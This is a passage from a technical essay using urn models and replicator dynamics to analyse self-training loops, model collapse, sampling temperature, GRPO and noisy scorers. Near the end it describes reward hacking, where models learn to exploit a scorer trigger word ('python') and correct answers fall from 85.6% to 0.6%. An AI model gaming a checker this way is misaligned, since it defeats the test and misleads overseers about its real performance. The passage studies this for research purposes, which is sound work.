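Some AI systems grow like these networks, because each new output descends from an earlier one. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, run and edit code. At each step, the system picks a parent from an archive, the parent rewrites its own code, and the child joins the archive if it can still edit code. An agent's past success affects its chance of being picked as a parent, but this is not a self-scoring loop, because programming tests supply the scores and the language model's weights stay fixed.

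The selection rule works against parents that already have many children. An agent's weight is

1/(1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children).

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks starts with about ten times the weight of one that solves 20%. Each working child reduces an agent's weight, and after ten the 50% agent's weight is slightly below that of a 20% agent with no children. This is the opposite of preferential attachment, where a node's existing links increase its chances of gaining more.

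The penalty applies to individual agents, however, and a family can still snowball. Take a lineage of N agents with equal scores. Every agent except the founder is the child of another, so together they have N − 1 working children. It follows that the sum of 1/(1 + children) over the lineage lies between N/2 and N. The lineage's total weight is then roughly proportional to its size, as in an urn with linear feedback, with the score in the role of quality. The rule spreads reproduction among relatives but does not stop a large family from growing in proportion to its size. (This is an approximation, since real children score better or worse than their parents.)

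Over 80 steps, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14% to 38% on a second benchmark, Polyglot. A greedy version that always chose the best-scoring parent reached 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30% on Polyglot. A version that kept only the latest agent reached 23% and 14%. Two ancestors of the final best agent on SWE-bench scored below their parents, so a greedy rule would probably have abandoned them.

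These results support keeping several lines alive, but they are weaker evidence for the child penalty itself, because the greedy version removed both the penalty and the random choice. There is also little evidence on how much results vary between runs. Zhang and colleagues report three runs of the full method on Polyglot, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The gap to the greedy version is larger than that standard deviation, but the paper reports no similar measure for SWE-bench, where a single run cost about $22,000.

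Later systems differ on how to treat prolific parents. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept the penalty on them and held the selection rule fixed in its main experiments, even though its agents could rewrite the procedure that generates improvements. The Huxley–Gödel Machine does nearly the opposite. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it scores an agent by the combined performance of all its descendants, so successful children count in a parent's favour. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) says that the system makes a random draw for each agent, based on counts of successes and failures, and selects the agent with the largest draw. The result depends mainly on the success rate, so having many descendants helps an agent little if their results are poor.

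### Supply from outside

Now suppose that a fraction w of the new balls comes from outside the urn, and that a fraction r of those is red. The remaining balls follow Pólya's rule. The urn function is

f(x) = wr + (1 − w)x,

which is the sloping line a + bx again, with a = wr and b = 1 − w. The share therefore returns to a/(1 − b), which here is wr/w = r. Surprisingly, the size of the inflow has no effect on the destination. Even a 1% inflow eventually gives the urn the composition of the outside source, wherever it started.

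A larger inflow reduces an early lead faster, because the distance from r shrinks as n^(−w). To halve the lead, the number of balls must grow fourfold if half the new balls come from outside, and about a thousandfold if a tenth do. At 1%, it must grow by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, which will never happen. In theory, a small constant inflow, such as a little fresh human data in each round of training, eventually removes the dependence on early draws, but in practice that dependence can persist for a very long time.

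Even then, the early leader may stay narrowly ahead. If r is one half, an early lead, measured in balls, grows as n^(1 − w), while chance fluctuations grow as √n. When w is below one half, the lead grows faster, so the first colour to get clearly in front usually stays there while both shares approach 50%. Franchini describes a similar effect in growing networks whose nodes copy the majority colour of three earlier nodes, with errors. For some error rates, the colours approach an even split, yet the final majority still carries information about the initial one. This matters for any procedure that depends only on which option is ahead, such as a majority vote.

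The stronger the feedback, the larger the inflow required to keep the colors balanced. If the inside balls follow the power rule with exponent g and half the outside balls are red, the slope of the urn function at an even split is (1 − w)g. The urn settles at an even split only if w is above 1 − 1/g, which is 9% for g = 1.1 and 50% for g = 2. With g = 2 and a 10% inflow, early draws still determine which color wins, and its share settles at about 95%. The inflow keeps the other color at about 5%, so it could still recover if the rule later changed.

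Crime reports from residents are an inflow of this kind in the policing urn, because people report crimes regardless of where police patrol. Ensign and colleagues found that reports weaken the runaway feedback but cannot remove it. In a simplified calculation, the discovery rates stay at 11% and 10%, and reports are split 52:48, in line with true crime. The first area's share settles at 55% if reports make up half of the new records, and at 70% if they make up a tenth. The starting point no longer matters in either case, but the urn still exaggerates the difference between the areas, because police continue to discover more incidents in whichever area they visit more.

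Selection can also reduce errors. Franchini proposes an urn model of a growing memory in which some stored items are wrong, and wrong items make further errors more likely. Suppose the chance that a new candidate is wrong is 0.1 + 0.8x, where x is the share of wrong items already stored. Without a filter, half of the memory ends up wrong. A filter that accepts 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones lowers that to about 3%. The improvement is so large because rejecting an error also prevents some later ones. This result depends on the filter's acceptance rates staying the same as the memory fills, which may not happen if a model uses that same memory to judge candidates.

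## Training on unscored outputs: temperature and kept data

When a model trains on its own unscored samples, any rich-get-richer effect has to come from how the model samples and what happens to the old training data. This loop is the baseline for judging what scores add. Urn mathematics also fits this loop best because a training set that keeps every sample, unlike the model's weights, is a running count of past outputs.

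### Temperature as a feedback exponent

Temperature, written T, controls how predictable a model's samples are. It raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two options, a share x becomes τ(x), where τ is the power-feedback urn function with exponent 1/T. At T = 0.7 the exponent is about 1.43, and a share of 0.6 becomes about 0.64. The share stays at 0.6 at T = 1 and falls to about 0.57 at T = 1.5.

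*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) studies a training loop based on this rule. The loop starts with a set of real examples. In each round, the model generates one output at temperature T, the output joins the data, and the model retrains on all the data. If the data hold k items and one option has share x, the expected change in that share is (τ(x) − x)/(k + 1), as in a nonlinear urn with τ as its urn function. If the retrained model reproduces the proportions in its data perfectly, the loop is exactly such an urn process, in which the training set is the urn, each item is a ball, and the feedback exponent is 1/T. Each round changes the shares very little. With 1,000 items and a share of 0.6, sampling at T = 0.7 raises the share by an average of 0.00004.

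Below T = 1, the exponent is above 1, so the monopoly theorem applies and a single output eventually receives every new sample. Which output wins depends largely on the real examples the loop started from. For example, if 523 of 1,000 starting examples contain one of two options and T = 0.7, the square-root rule for decisive leads implies that this option wins about 98% of the time.

At temperature T = 1, the loop is Pólya's urn. The shares drift by a limited amount and settle, and they drift less when the original data set is larger.

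Above T = 1, the shares flatten until all surviving outputs are equally likely, which is the "heat death" of the title. An output with a share of exactly zero stays at zero. Flattening is the opposite of lock-in, but it also destroys what the model learned, because a right answer ends up no more likely than any surviving wrong one.

Marchi and colleagues prove versions of these results that allow for imperfect training, under two assumptions. The first is that temperature keeps the options in the same order and always sharpens, always flattens or does nothing, which they show is true of the standard formula. The second is that the trained model always stays within a small distance of the proportions in its data. At T = 1, the drift stays bounded only if the fitting errors also cancel on average. If the errors are consistently in one direction, the shares can end up almost anywhere.

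The theorem also fits language models imperfectly because they apply temperature to one word at a time, not to complete answers. Suppose a model begins with "Yes" 60% of the time and then has ten equally likely ways to continue, while "No", at 40%, always ends the answer. The most likely complete text is "No", since each "Yes" text has only a 6% chance. Raising the probabilities of complete texts to the power 1/0.7 and renormalising would increase "No" to 60%. Ordinary sampling at T = 0.7 sharpens the first word instead, so "No" falls to 36%. The urn function is exact for the next word in a fixed context but only approximate for whole answers, and it can predict that an answer will become more likely when sampling makes it less likely.

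### Keeping the data or replacing it

The treatment of old data can also change while the temperature stays at 1. Suppose each generation of the model trains on N samples from the previous generation, and the engineers then throw those samples away. If the model always reproduces the proportions in its sample, this training loop is exactly the Wright–Fisher model, which population geneticists use for genetic drift and in which each generation of N gene copies is a random draw from the one before.

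Lock-in can happen here even though no feedback favours the leader. An option's expected share in the next generation equals its current share, as in Pólya's urn. But the steps don't shrink over time as the urn's do, so the shares keep wandering until one option has everything, and after that no other option can return. Because the expected share stays constant, an option that starts at 30% must take over in 30% of runs. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) derives this result for an idealized model that has a fixed set of possible outputs and makes no fitting errors.

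This loss of diversity is slow, though. Diversity here is the probability that two random draws from the model differ. The model's proportions come from N samples, so with probability 1/N both draws trace back to the same sample and must match. Otherwise, they trace back to two independent draws from the previous generation. Expected diversity is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/N each generation. With 100 samples per generation, it halves in about 69 generations. If two options start evenly split, one takes over after about 140 generations on average. With 10,000 samples, diversity takes about 6,900 generations to halve.

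Rare options disappear much sooner. An option with a 1% share has a 37% chance of being absent from the next 100 samples, and once absent, it never returns. In a language model, N is the number of times a particular context comes up, which can be small even in a large training set.

If the engineers keep all the data and add N new samples each time, the second batch is half of the total, the third is a third, and so on. The random error that a batch contributes, measured as a variance, shrinks with the square of that fraction. Relative to the error from the first N real examples, the total is at most

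1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64.

However long the loop runs, the expected squared error is at most π²/6 (about 1.64) times what it was after training once on real data. Dey and Donoho (2024) call this the π²/6 pathway and argue that it holds for a wide family of statistical models. *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) proves a looser limit of 1 + π²/6 for a model that predicts the next word from a fixed list.

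Diversity also survives when each new batch is added to the old data. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) show in *Collapse or Thrive?* that when a model repeatedly refits a one-dimensional bell curve to accumulating data, the expected variance tends to its original value times sin(π/√N)/(π/√N), where N is the number of samples per generation. With N = 100, that is 98.4% of the original variance. The same factor applies to expected diversity in the urn, because each generation multiplies it by 1 − f²/N, where f is the new batch's share of the accumulated data. If each batch replaces the old data instead, all the diversity is eventually lost, even with the same 100 samples per generation.

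Keeping old data slows the effect of a low temperature but does not cancel it. The loop of Marchi and colleagues keeps all its data and still collapses below T = 1. At T = 0.7, with samples large enough to ignore chance, replacing the data each generation raises a 60% share above 90% in five generations. If the old data is kept, the data set has to grow roughly a hundredfold before the share gets that high.

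### The model-collapse experiments

Shumailov and colleagues, whose experiment made "model collapse" a common phrase, trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later generation on text from the one before. They measured each model's perplexity on real articles, which is how badly it predicts the text (lower is better). A model trained on the real articles scored 34. Later generations trained without any original data scored 20 to 28 points higher. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, perplexity rose only slightly.

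The result fits the replacement model, but it does not separate the effect of drift from other causes. The experiment generated text with five-way beam search, which follows the five most likely continuations at each step to find a highly probable text. This sharpens the output much as a low temperature does. The decline also took fewer than ten generations, whereas drift alone would take far longer to erode common patterns. Sharpened sampling and imperfect training probably caused much of the decline.

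Experiments on image models separate the two influences better. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) retrained generators of faces and handwritten digits on their own output, with and without a sampling bias towards typical images. Without the bias, both quality and variety fell within a few generations. The bias kept the pictures realistic but made variety fall faster, until the digit model was producing close copies of a single set of ten digits. An exponent above 1 should have this effect, and the loss of variety would be easy to miss when looking at one picture at a time.

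Alemohammad and colleagues also concluded that a fixed set of real images only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) ran different experiments in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They attributed collapse to deleting old data and found that keeping it as new data is added avoids collapse. These results conflict less than they seem to, because an error that rises for six generations may still level off later, as it should under the π²/6 limit when sampling is unbiased.

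Kazdan and colleagues tested whether keeping earlier data prevents collapse in settings where others had reported it. In one test, they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of instructions and replies. The error on real text kept climbing when each generation's data replaced the last, but stayed stable when the data accumulated.

Accumulation makes each round of training require more compute, so the team also tried a compromise in which all data stay in a pool but each model trains on a fixed-size random sample from it. Across five kinds of model, error rose faster than under full accumulation but more slowly than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. This is because, as in the urn, sampling from the pool adds noise to every generation, but each new batch is a shrinking fraction of the pool, so the total noise is finite.

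*When Models Don't Collapse* proves that accumulating data avoids collapse under standard statistical conditions, even as the real fraction of the data approaches zero. It also constructs models that violate those conditions and collapse arbitrarily fast, even with the original data still in the training set. Nobody has shown that large neural networks meet the conditions, so the Gemma results are stronger evidence about such networks than the theorem is.

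### Fresh human data

Kept data limit the damage but add no new information about the world. Bakshi and Chakraborty show that without fresh real examples, no schedule of retraining makes their next-word model more accurate on average than its first version. With them, the effect is easy to calculate. Let a fraction α of each generation's N examples be fresh, and discard the old data. If R₀ is the expected squared error after the first round of training, the error after round t is

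R_t = R₀ + (1 − 1/N)(1 − α)² R_(t−1).

Each round adds new sampling error and carries over part of the old error. With N = 1,000, the error levels off at 1,000 times R₀ with no fresh data, 48 times with 1% fresh data, 5.2 times with 10%, and 1.3 times with 50%. Making 1% of the data fresh therefore cuts the eventual error by about 95%. If N grows without limit while the fresh share α stays constant, the error goes to zero.

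Researchers appear to disagree about whether the fresh fraction can safely shrink over time. According to *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It*, gradually reducing it inevitably fails in the long run. Bakshi and Chakraborty find that it can work if the fraction α falls slowly and the number of samples N grows quickly, for example with α proportional to 1/t and N to t². The growth is essential under their formula, because with N fixed and α falling to zero, the error climbs back to 1,000 times R₀.

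These figures are for T = 1. At lower temperatures, the fresh data also have to counteract the sharpening. If the fresh data are evenly split between two options, the rule for a constant inflow from outside the urn implies that the options stay balanced only when the fresh fraction exceeds 1 − T, which is 30% at T = 0.7.

The timing of human data also matters. In a 2026 experiment by Srivastava, GPT-2 trained on its own text for nine generations, and some runs added 25% human text to the training data at a single generation. Perplexity on a test novel ended at 30.7 times its starting value without the human text, 18.1 times when it was added at generation 1, and 2.3 times when it was added at generation 8. Adding it early helps less because each generation's training data replaces the previous generation's, so the human text is not kept.

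The human text in that test came from the other half of the same novel, which makes the result look better than it would with less closely matched text. In a similar run that used the King James Bible instead, adding the text late still helped, but adding it early usually made the final model slightly worse. Fresh data are useful to the extent that they come from the distribution the model is supposed to learn.

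### Where GPT-2 departs from the urn

Srivastava's main experiment varied the temperature at which GPT-2 generated its own training data, and replaced the data at each generation. The table compares the ninth generation with the original model. Collision entropy measures how rarely two words drawn at random from a text match, and each extra bit halves the chance of a match.

| Training temperature | Distinct words | Collision entropy (bits) | Perplexity on human text |
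|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −95% | −1.50 | 11.6 times |
| 0.90 | −87% | −0.89 | 7.8 times |
| 1.00 | −43% | +0.94 | 3.8 times |
| 1.10 | +85% | +4.87 | 8.1 times |
| 1.25 | +172% | +6.62 | 45 times |
| 1.50 | +248% | +7.25 | 110 times |

The results broadly match what the urn model predicts. Low temperatures narrowed the vocabulary, high temperatures flattened its distribution, and T = 1 did the least harm. Perplexity worsened in every row, so a model can get worse whether its diversity falls or rises.

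The T = 1 row fits the Wright–Fisher model only in part. Distinct words fell by 43% in samples of roughly 50,000 to 70,000 words (24% in the first 13,000 words), which is consistent with rare words going missing from one sample and never coming back. But collision entropy rose by nearly a bit in both measurements, so the chance that two words match almost halved. In the Wright–Fisher model, that chance can only rise on average. Drift is also far too weak to cause a change this large. With 13,000 samples a generation, the chance that two words differ would fall by less than 0.1% over nine generations.

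Almost all of the change came from the ten most common words, which became less dominant. All ten were grammatical words like "the" and "of". The simple urn mispredicts these words partly because it has one set of shares, whereas a language model has a different set for every context, and a text's word frequencies are an average over all its contexts. That average can become more even because each context's predictions flatten or because the contexts become less alike.

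GPT-2's predictions themselves flattened. On human text, the probability it gave to words outside its top 50 rose from 23% to 29%. This points to the second reason, that a neural network doesn't copy its sample perfectly as the urn does. If training errors consistently shift probability away from common words, they don't cancel out, and the bounded drift that Marchi and colleagues derive for T = 1 no longer follows.

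A simulation partly supports this explanation. Srivastava blended 2% uniform noise into a simple one-context model after each round of training. As in GPT-2, the most common word began to lose dominance at a lower temperature than the one at which vocabulary began to grow. The temperatures did not match GPT-2's, and the experiment does not isolate the cause.

Evenness does not always rise. At T = 1, collision entropy barely changed in several other models and languages, and it fell in Hindi and Chinese. Training GPT-2 on human text also reduced its vocabulary and made its most common word less dominant, while perplexity improved, so these two changes together are not a reliable sign of damage.

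Besides temperature, samplers often use a setting called top-p, which keeps just enough of the most likely words to reach a total probability p and discards the rest before sampling. In urn terms, the chance of drawing a discarded option is exactly zero. At T = 1, a top-p of 0.8 removed 95% of GPT-2's distinct words, as many as a temperature of 0.7 did.

Settings that are easy to overlook can change the results. One small Qwen model came with a default penalty on repeated words, and with top-p at 0.8 its collision entropy rose by 0.47 bits. When Srivastava removed the penalty, the entropy fell by 1.18 bits. Srivastava also reports that Yangze Liu and Zhongyi Han (2026) traced a rapid loss of vocabulary to software that replayed the same random draws in every generation, which breaks the urn model's assumption that each draw is independent.

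Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, tested another prediction of the urn model, that rarity determines what disappears, using 17 features of English in five models over eleven generations. Across all five models, a feature's grammatical depth (roughly, how many nested grammatical relations it needs) predicted its decline better than its rarity did, with rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.23. In GPT-2, connectives such as "however" more than doubled, while question marks fell by 92% and passive constructions by 56%.

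One explanation is that a construction needing several choices in a row loses probability to sharpening at each one. Liu sampled at T = 0.9, where a choice with a 40% probability falls to 38.9%. Three such choices in a row fall from 6.4% to 5.9%, a relative loss three times as large. However, the evidence for depth is uneven. In GPT-2 alone the correlation was 0.37, which could easily be chance, and exclamation marks fell by 99% even though they need no grammar. The sampler also penalized repetition, which may have affected punctuation marks directly. The results do establish that treating each feature as an independent colour, where only its share matters, misses much of what determines which parts of a language survive.

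## Selection by a fixed score: replicator dynamics and policy gradients

Scoring lets training favor some answers over others. In the simplest case, each answer's score is fixed, however common the answer is. A checker with an answer key scores this way, unlike a majority vote, which rewards an answer for being common. When scores are fixed, a higher-scoring answer eventually overtakes an early leader from almost any starting share, although this can take a very long time with common training algorithms.

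### The exponential update

Training should raise the model's average score without changing the model too much in one step. Let p_i be the current probability of answer i, s_i its score, and q_i its probability after the update. One way to balance the two aims is to choose the q_i that maximize

Σ q_i s_i − β Σ q_i log(q_i/p_i).

The first sum is the new average score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets how heavily that distance counts. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, any gain for one answer comes at the expense of others. At the maximum, no such trade can help, so s_i − β log(q_i/p_i) must be the same number for every answer. Solving for q_i gives

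q_i = p_i exp(s_i/β) / Z,

where Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. As Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, this rule has several names, including Hedge and multiplicative weights.

Suppose β = 1, the correct answer scores 1, and all others score 0. Each round then multiplies the correct answer's odds by e, or about 2.72. A share of 0.20 becomes 0.40, then 0.65, then 0.83. The multiplier is the same at any share, so even a correct answer that starts at one in a million passes one half in the fourteenth round.

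This compounding happens only if the KL distance is measured from the latest version of the model. The original GRPO measures it from a fixed reference, such as the model before training. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that each round then applies the exponential factor to the same reference probabilities, so the gains don't accumulate. The rate of correct answers settles above its starting value, but possibly well below 100%. With β = 1 and a starting rate of 20%, Mroueh's formula gives a final rate of about 68%.

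### Replicator dynamics

Now let the step size η = 1/β be small. Then exp(ηs_i) is close to 1 + ηs_i, and Z is close to 1 + ηs̄, where s̄ is the average score under the current probabilities. The change in p_i is therefore about ηp_i(s_i − s̄). Shrinking the steps to zero gives the replicator equation,

dp_i/dt = p_i(s_i − s̄).

Biologists use it for populations, with p_i as the share of a type and s_i as its reproductive success.

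The equation preserves the ratio between the shares of equally scored answers, though it looks rich-get-richer because the gain per step is proportional to p_i. Suppose two answers both score 1, with shares of 30% and 3%, and everything else scores 0. With η = 0.1, the first gains about 2 percentage points in a step and the second about 0.2. Both grow at the same relative rate, so their ratio stays at ten to one. If the rarer answer has a higher score, it grows at a higher rate, and its share relative to the more common answer's rises from the first step.

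For fixed scores, the exponential update lands exactly on the replicator curve at any step size, but this is no longer true if scores change with the shares. *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, by Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, compares three learning rules, including the exponential one, that all approach the replicator dynamics as the step size shrinks. When the steps are not small, the three can behave very differently, even in very simple games.

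The link to reinforcement learning is older than language models. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, studied a learner from mathematical psychology that adjusts its choice probabilities after each reward. In a simple version of the rule, the learner picks option i, receives a reward r between 0 and 1, raises p_i by αr(1 − p_i), and lowers every other p_j by αrp_j. Option i thus gains αs_i(1 − p_i) on average when the learner picks it, which happens with probability p_i, and loses αs_jp_i when the learner picks some other option j. Averaged over all picks, the change is

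αp_i(s_i − s̄),

which is one small replicator step. If every option pays the same, the average change is zero, as in Pólya's urn. Börgers and Sarin gave conditions under which the learner's whole path, and not just its average step, approaches the replicator path as the steps shrink. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) describes several other reinforcement rules that lead to the same equation.

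### Why policy gradients are slower for rare answers

Engineers usually train language models with policy gradients, which adjust logits rather than probabilities. Logits are unrestricted numbers θ_i that the softmax function turns into probabilities, p_i = exp(θ_i)/Σ exp(θ_j). The gradient of the average score with respect to θ_i is

p_i(s_i − s̄).

The exponential update changes the logits in proportion to s_i − s̄, without the factor p_i. With two options that score 1 and 0, let p be the share of the better one. The policy gradient widens the gap between their logits at the rate 2p(1 − p), and converting logits back into probabilities multiplies by p(1 − p) again:

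replicator: dp/dt = p(1 − p)

softmax policy gradient: dp/dt = 2[p(1 − p)]².

At a share of 50%, the second speed is half the first. At 1%, it is only 2% of the first.

The extra factor reflects how often the model produces each answer. A model that gives the correct answer 1% of the time can reinforce it in only 1% of its samples. A replicator update would have to give each of those samples 100 times the weight to make up for their rarity. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this correction cancels out of the sampled policy gradient but stays in the replicator version, making it noisier. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points out that a natural gradient, which measures step size by the change in probabilities instead of logits, also recovers the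 replicator equation.

GRPO lies between the two. It divides each advantage (an answer's score minus the average) by the standard deviation of the scores, which for scores of 0 and 1 is √(p(1 − p)). The division helps most when correct answers are rare. It lowers the power of p(1 − p) from 2 to 3/2, as Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive in *Rate or Fate?* The table compares how long the better of two answers takes to reach a 50% share, with each rule's time from a 10% start set to 1.

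| Starting share | Replicator | GRPO | Softmax policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 2.1 | 3.7 | 8.1 |
| 0.1% | 3.1 | 12 | 76 |
| 0.01% | 4.2 | 37 | 754 |

With three or more options, a policy gradient can move towards the wrong one for a while. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The first two options both score above the average of 0.149, but the second is five times as common as the first, so its logit initially rises 4.4 times as fast. The policy moves towards the second-best option and takes more than 7,000 steps to escape. Under the replicator equation, the best option would gain on the second-best from the start.

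Softmax policy gradients with exact averages eventually find the best option. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that after t steps the average score is within 5/(tc²) of the best possible, where c is the lowest probability the best option has had so far. If c is 0.01, the bound guarantees a gap below 0.1 only after 500,000 steps. The bound is pessimistic, but a loop that stops after a thousand steps may well look locked in.

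The same slowness appears when the best option changes. Hennes and colleagues tested this with a coin-matching game where the opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. They measured how far each learner's total score fell short of what the best single choice would have scored. Hedge's shortfall stayed nearly constant regardless of the game's length. The policy gradient's shortfall grew with the game's length, and in direct proportion to it when they added a third option that always loses. Correcting a faulty scorer late in training may therefore have little effect for some time, because the model by then rarely produces the answers that the corrected score would favour.

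### A scorer that makes random mistakes

Real scorers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. Rad and colleagues worked out what happens under GRPO if these errors are random. If a scorer accepts correct answers at rate a and wrong answers at rate b, its Youden's index, a measure from medical testing, is J = a − b. The index is 1 for a perfect scorer, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate.

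Let p now be the total probability of all correct answers. The average score is

pa + (1 − p)b = b + Jp.

A correct answer scores a on average, so its advantage is a − b − Jp = J(1 − p). A wrong answer scores b, so its advantage is −Jp. If J is positive, correct answers are above average and wrong ones below, whatever the value of p. With GRPO's division by the standard deviation σ, the share of correct answers changes at the rate

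dp/dt = C × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]².

The factor C depends on the step size and on how concentrated the probability is within the correct and wrong groups. Since C, σ and the squared term are positive, the sign of J determines the direction of change. When J is above 0, the share of correct answers rises towards 100% from any nonzero start. When J is 0, the share changes only by chance. When J is below 0, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues call the change at J = 0 a phase transition.

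A scorer can have a positive J even if most of the answers it rewards are wrong. Suppose 10% of the model's answers are correct, and the scorer accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Then 77% of the accepted answers are wrong. Training still shifts the model towards correct answers, because they earn 0.8 on average, which is above the overall average of 0.35, while wrong answers earn 0.3.

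The sign of J also determines what happens among the wrong answers. When J is positive, the commonest wrong answers lose ground fastest, so the remaining errors spread out. When J is negative, the wrong answer that was most common at the start generally ends up with everything. (Equally correct answers compete too, even with a perfect scorer.)

Rad and colleagues summarize the case of positive J as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows learning without changing where it ends. They estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. Their equation implies a larger slowdown on hard questions, because noise also raises σ. In the example above, where J is 0.5, learning runs at 31% of its speed with a perfect scorer. Noise leaves the endpoint unchanged only if nothing pulls the model back towards its starting point. With a KL penalty towards a fixed reference, accuracy settles at an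 intermediate level that depends on J.

### The experiment with Qwen2.5-3B

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems and 594 validation problems, and ran each program against unit tests to decide whether it was correct. They then corrupted the verdicts at random to produce a chosen J. This gave them precise control of the errors, but it was not a self-scoring loop, because the tests came from outside the model. They trained with GRPO and no KL penalty, sampling eight programs per problem, for 1,410 steps, or about two passes through the data. They ran each setting five times.

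Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt. The results after training were:

| J | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Validation problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

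The direction matches the theory in every row. At J = −0.1, the scorer was only slightly worse than a coin flip, yet training on its scores destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Part of that collapse may come from the training software, which gave zero reward to programs that ran past the length limit. Rad and colleagues note that this would have pushed the effective J even lower if the failing model wrote longer answers.

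J alone doesn't determine the speed of learning. Of the two scorers with J = 0.3, the one that rejected many correct programs did better than the one that accepted many wrong ones. Rad and colleagues connect this to the speed of the final approach to perfect accuracy, but their formulas for that stage favour the scorer that did worse. The standard deviation, σ, is a better explanation. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, σ is 0.19 with the scorer that rejected many correct programs and 0.44 with the other, so learning should start about 2.3 times as fast with the scorer that rejected many correct programs.

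The experiment doesn't show whether noise leaves the final result of training unchanged. After 1,410 steps, the models with noisy scorers were still behind, which could mean that they were learning more slowly or that they would have levelled off at a lower score. The theory also describes repeated training on one question, whereas here the model saw each training problem about twice and was tested on new problems. The improvement must have come largely from what the problems have in common. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) states that reducing training to one variable in this way is exact when each answer has its own logit and approximate for a neural network.

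Other experiments support the importance of J but show that other factors matter too. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and, with a set probability, reversed the test results for a whole group of samples. The average loss was at most about one percentage point at probabilities up to 20% (J = 0.6) and about two at 30% (J = 0.4), but performance dropped substantially at 40% and above. At a rate of 10%, reversing individual programs' results did more harm than reversing whole groups, although J was 0.8 in both cases.

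The effect of incorrect rewards also depends on the model being trained. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that reversed the rewards for a fraction of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72% on a mathematics test when 40% of the questions were affected, compared with 76% when none were. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

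### Where the theory stops

An answer with zero probability stays at zero under all of these rules, since each multiplies the existing probability. A softmax never gives exactly zero, but an answer the model never samples is in nearly the same position. With eight samples per question, an answer with a 0.1% probability appears in about one group in 125. If the other answers are all wrong and the scorer is perfect, all eight samples score 0 in every group without it, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. The answer would appear more often in larger groups. Otherwise, group size should mostly affect the noise when the score is fixed. Ghosh and colleagues found nearly the same average training curve with two group sizes in three models.

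The theory also assumes that the scorer's error rates stay the same as the policy changes. Suppose a scorer accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects all wrong ones except those containing a certain word, which it always accepts. At the start, 20% of answers are correct and 0.1% are wrong answers with that word. J is then 0.90, which looks excellent. Under the replicator equation, accuracy first climbs to about 99%. But wrong answers with the word score 1 and correct answers average only 0.9, so the wrong answers eventually take over and accuracy falls towards zero. By then J is −0.1, even though the scorer hasn't changed, because nearly every wrong answer contains the word.

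Gupta and Joshi report a real case of this kind. In arithmetic tasks with a checker that could be triggered by the word "python", the rate of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. A fixed-score model would predict both results, because honest attempts succeeded about 86% of the time, which is less often than a trick that always works but more often than one that works half the time. A persistent flaw in a scorer doesn't always cause such a collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) followed three model families trained with ordinary weak unit tests, for which J was positive. The share of wrong programs that passed shrank in one family, as the theory predicts, but stayed flat in the other two.

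So a fixed and informative score favours correct answers whatever their initial share, as long as the model samples them. The score is informative enough only if correct answers score higher on average than every kind of wrong answer the model can learn to produce, including kinds too rare at the start to affect J.

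## When scores are tied: the initial favourite, chance and step size

A fixed score can favour correct answers over wrong ones, but it cannot favour either of two answers that score the same. Such ties are common. For example, a mathematics problem may have one correct result and many valid derivations, which all receive the same score if only the result is checked. If training keeps one derivation and drops the rest, the model loses diversity without losing accuracy. Depending on the training rule and its step size, the derivation that remains may be the one that was most common at the start or one that became common through chance in sampling.

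### Why GRPO widens a lead among equals

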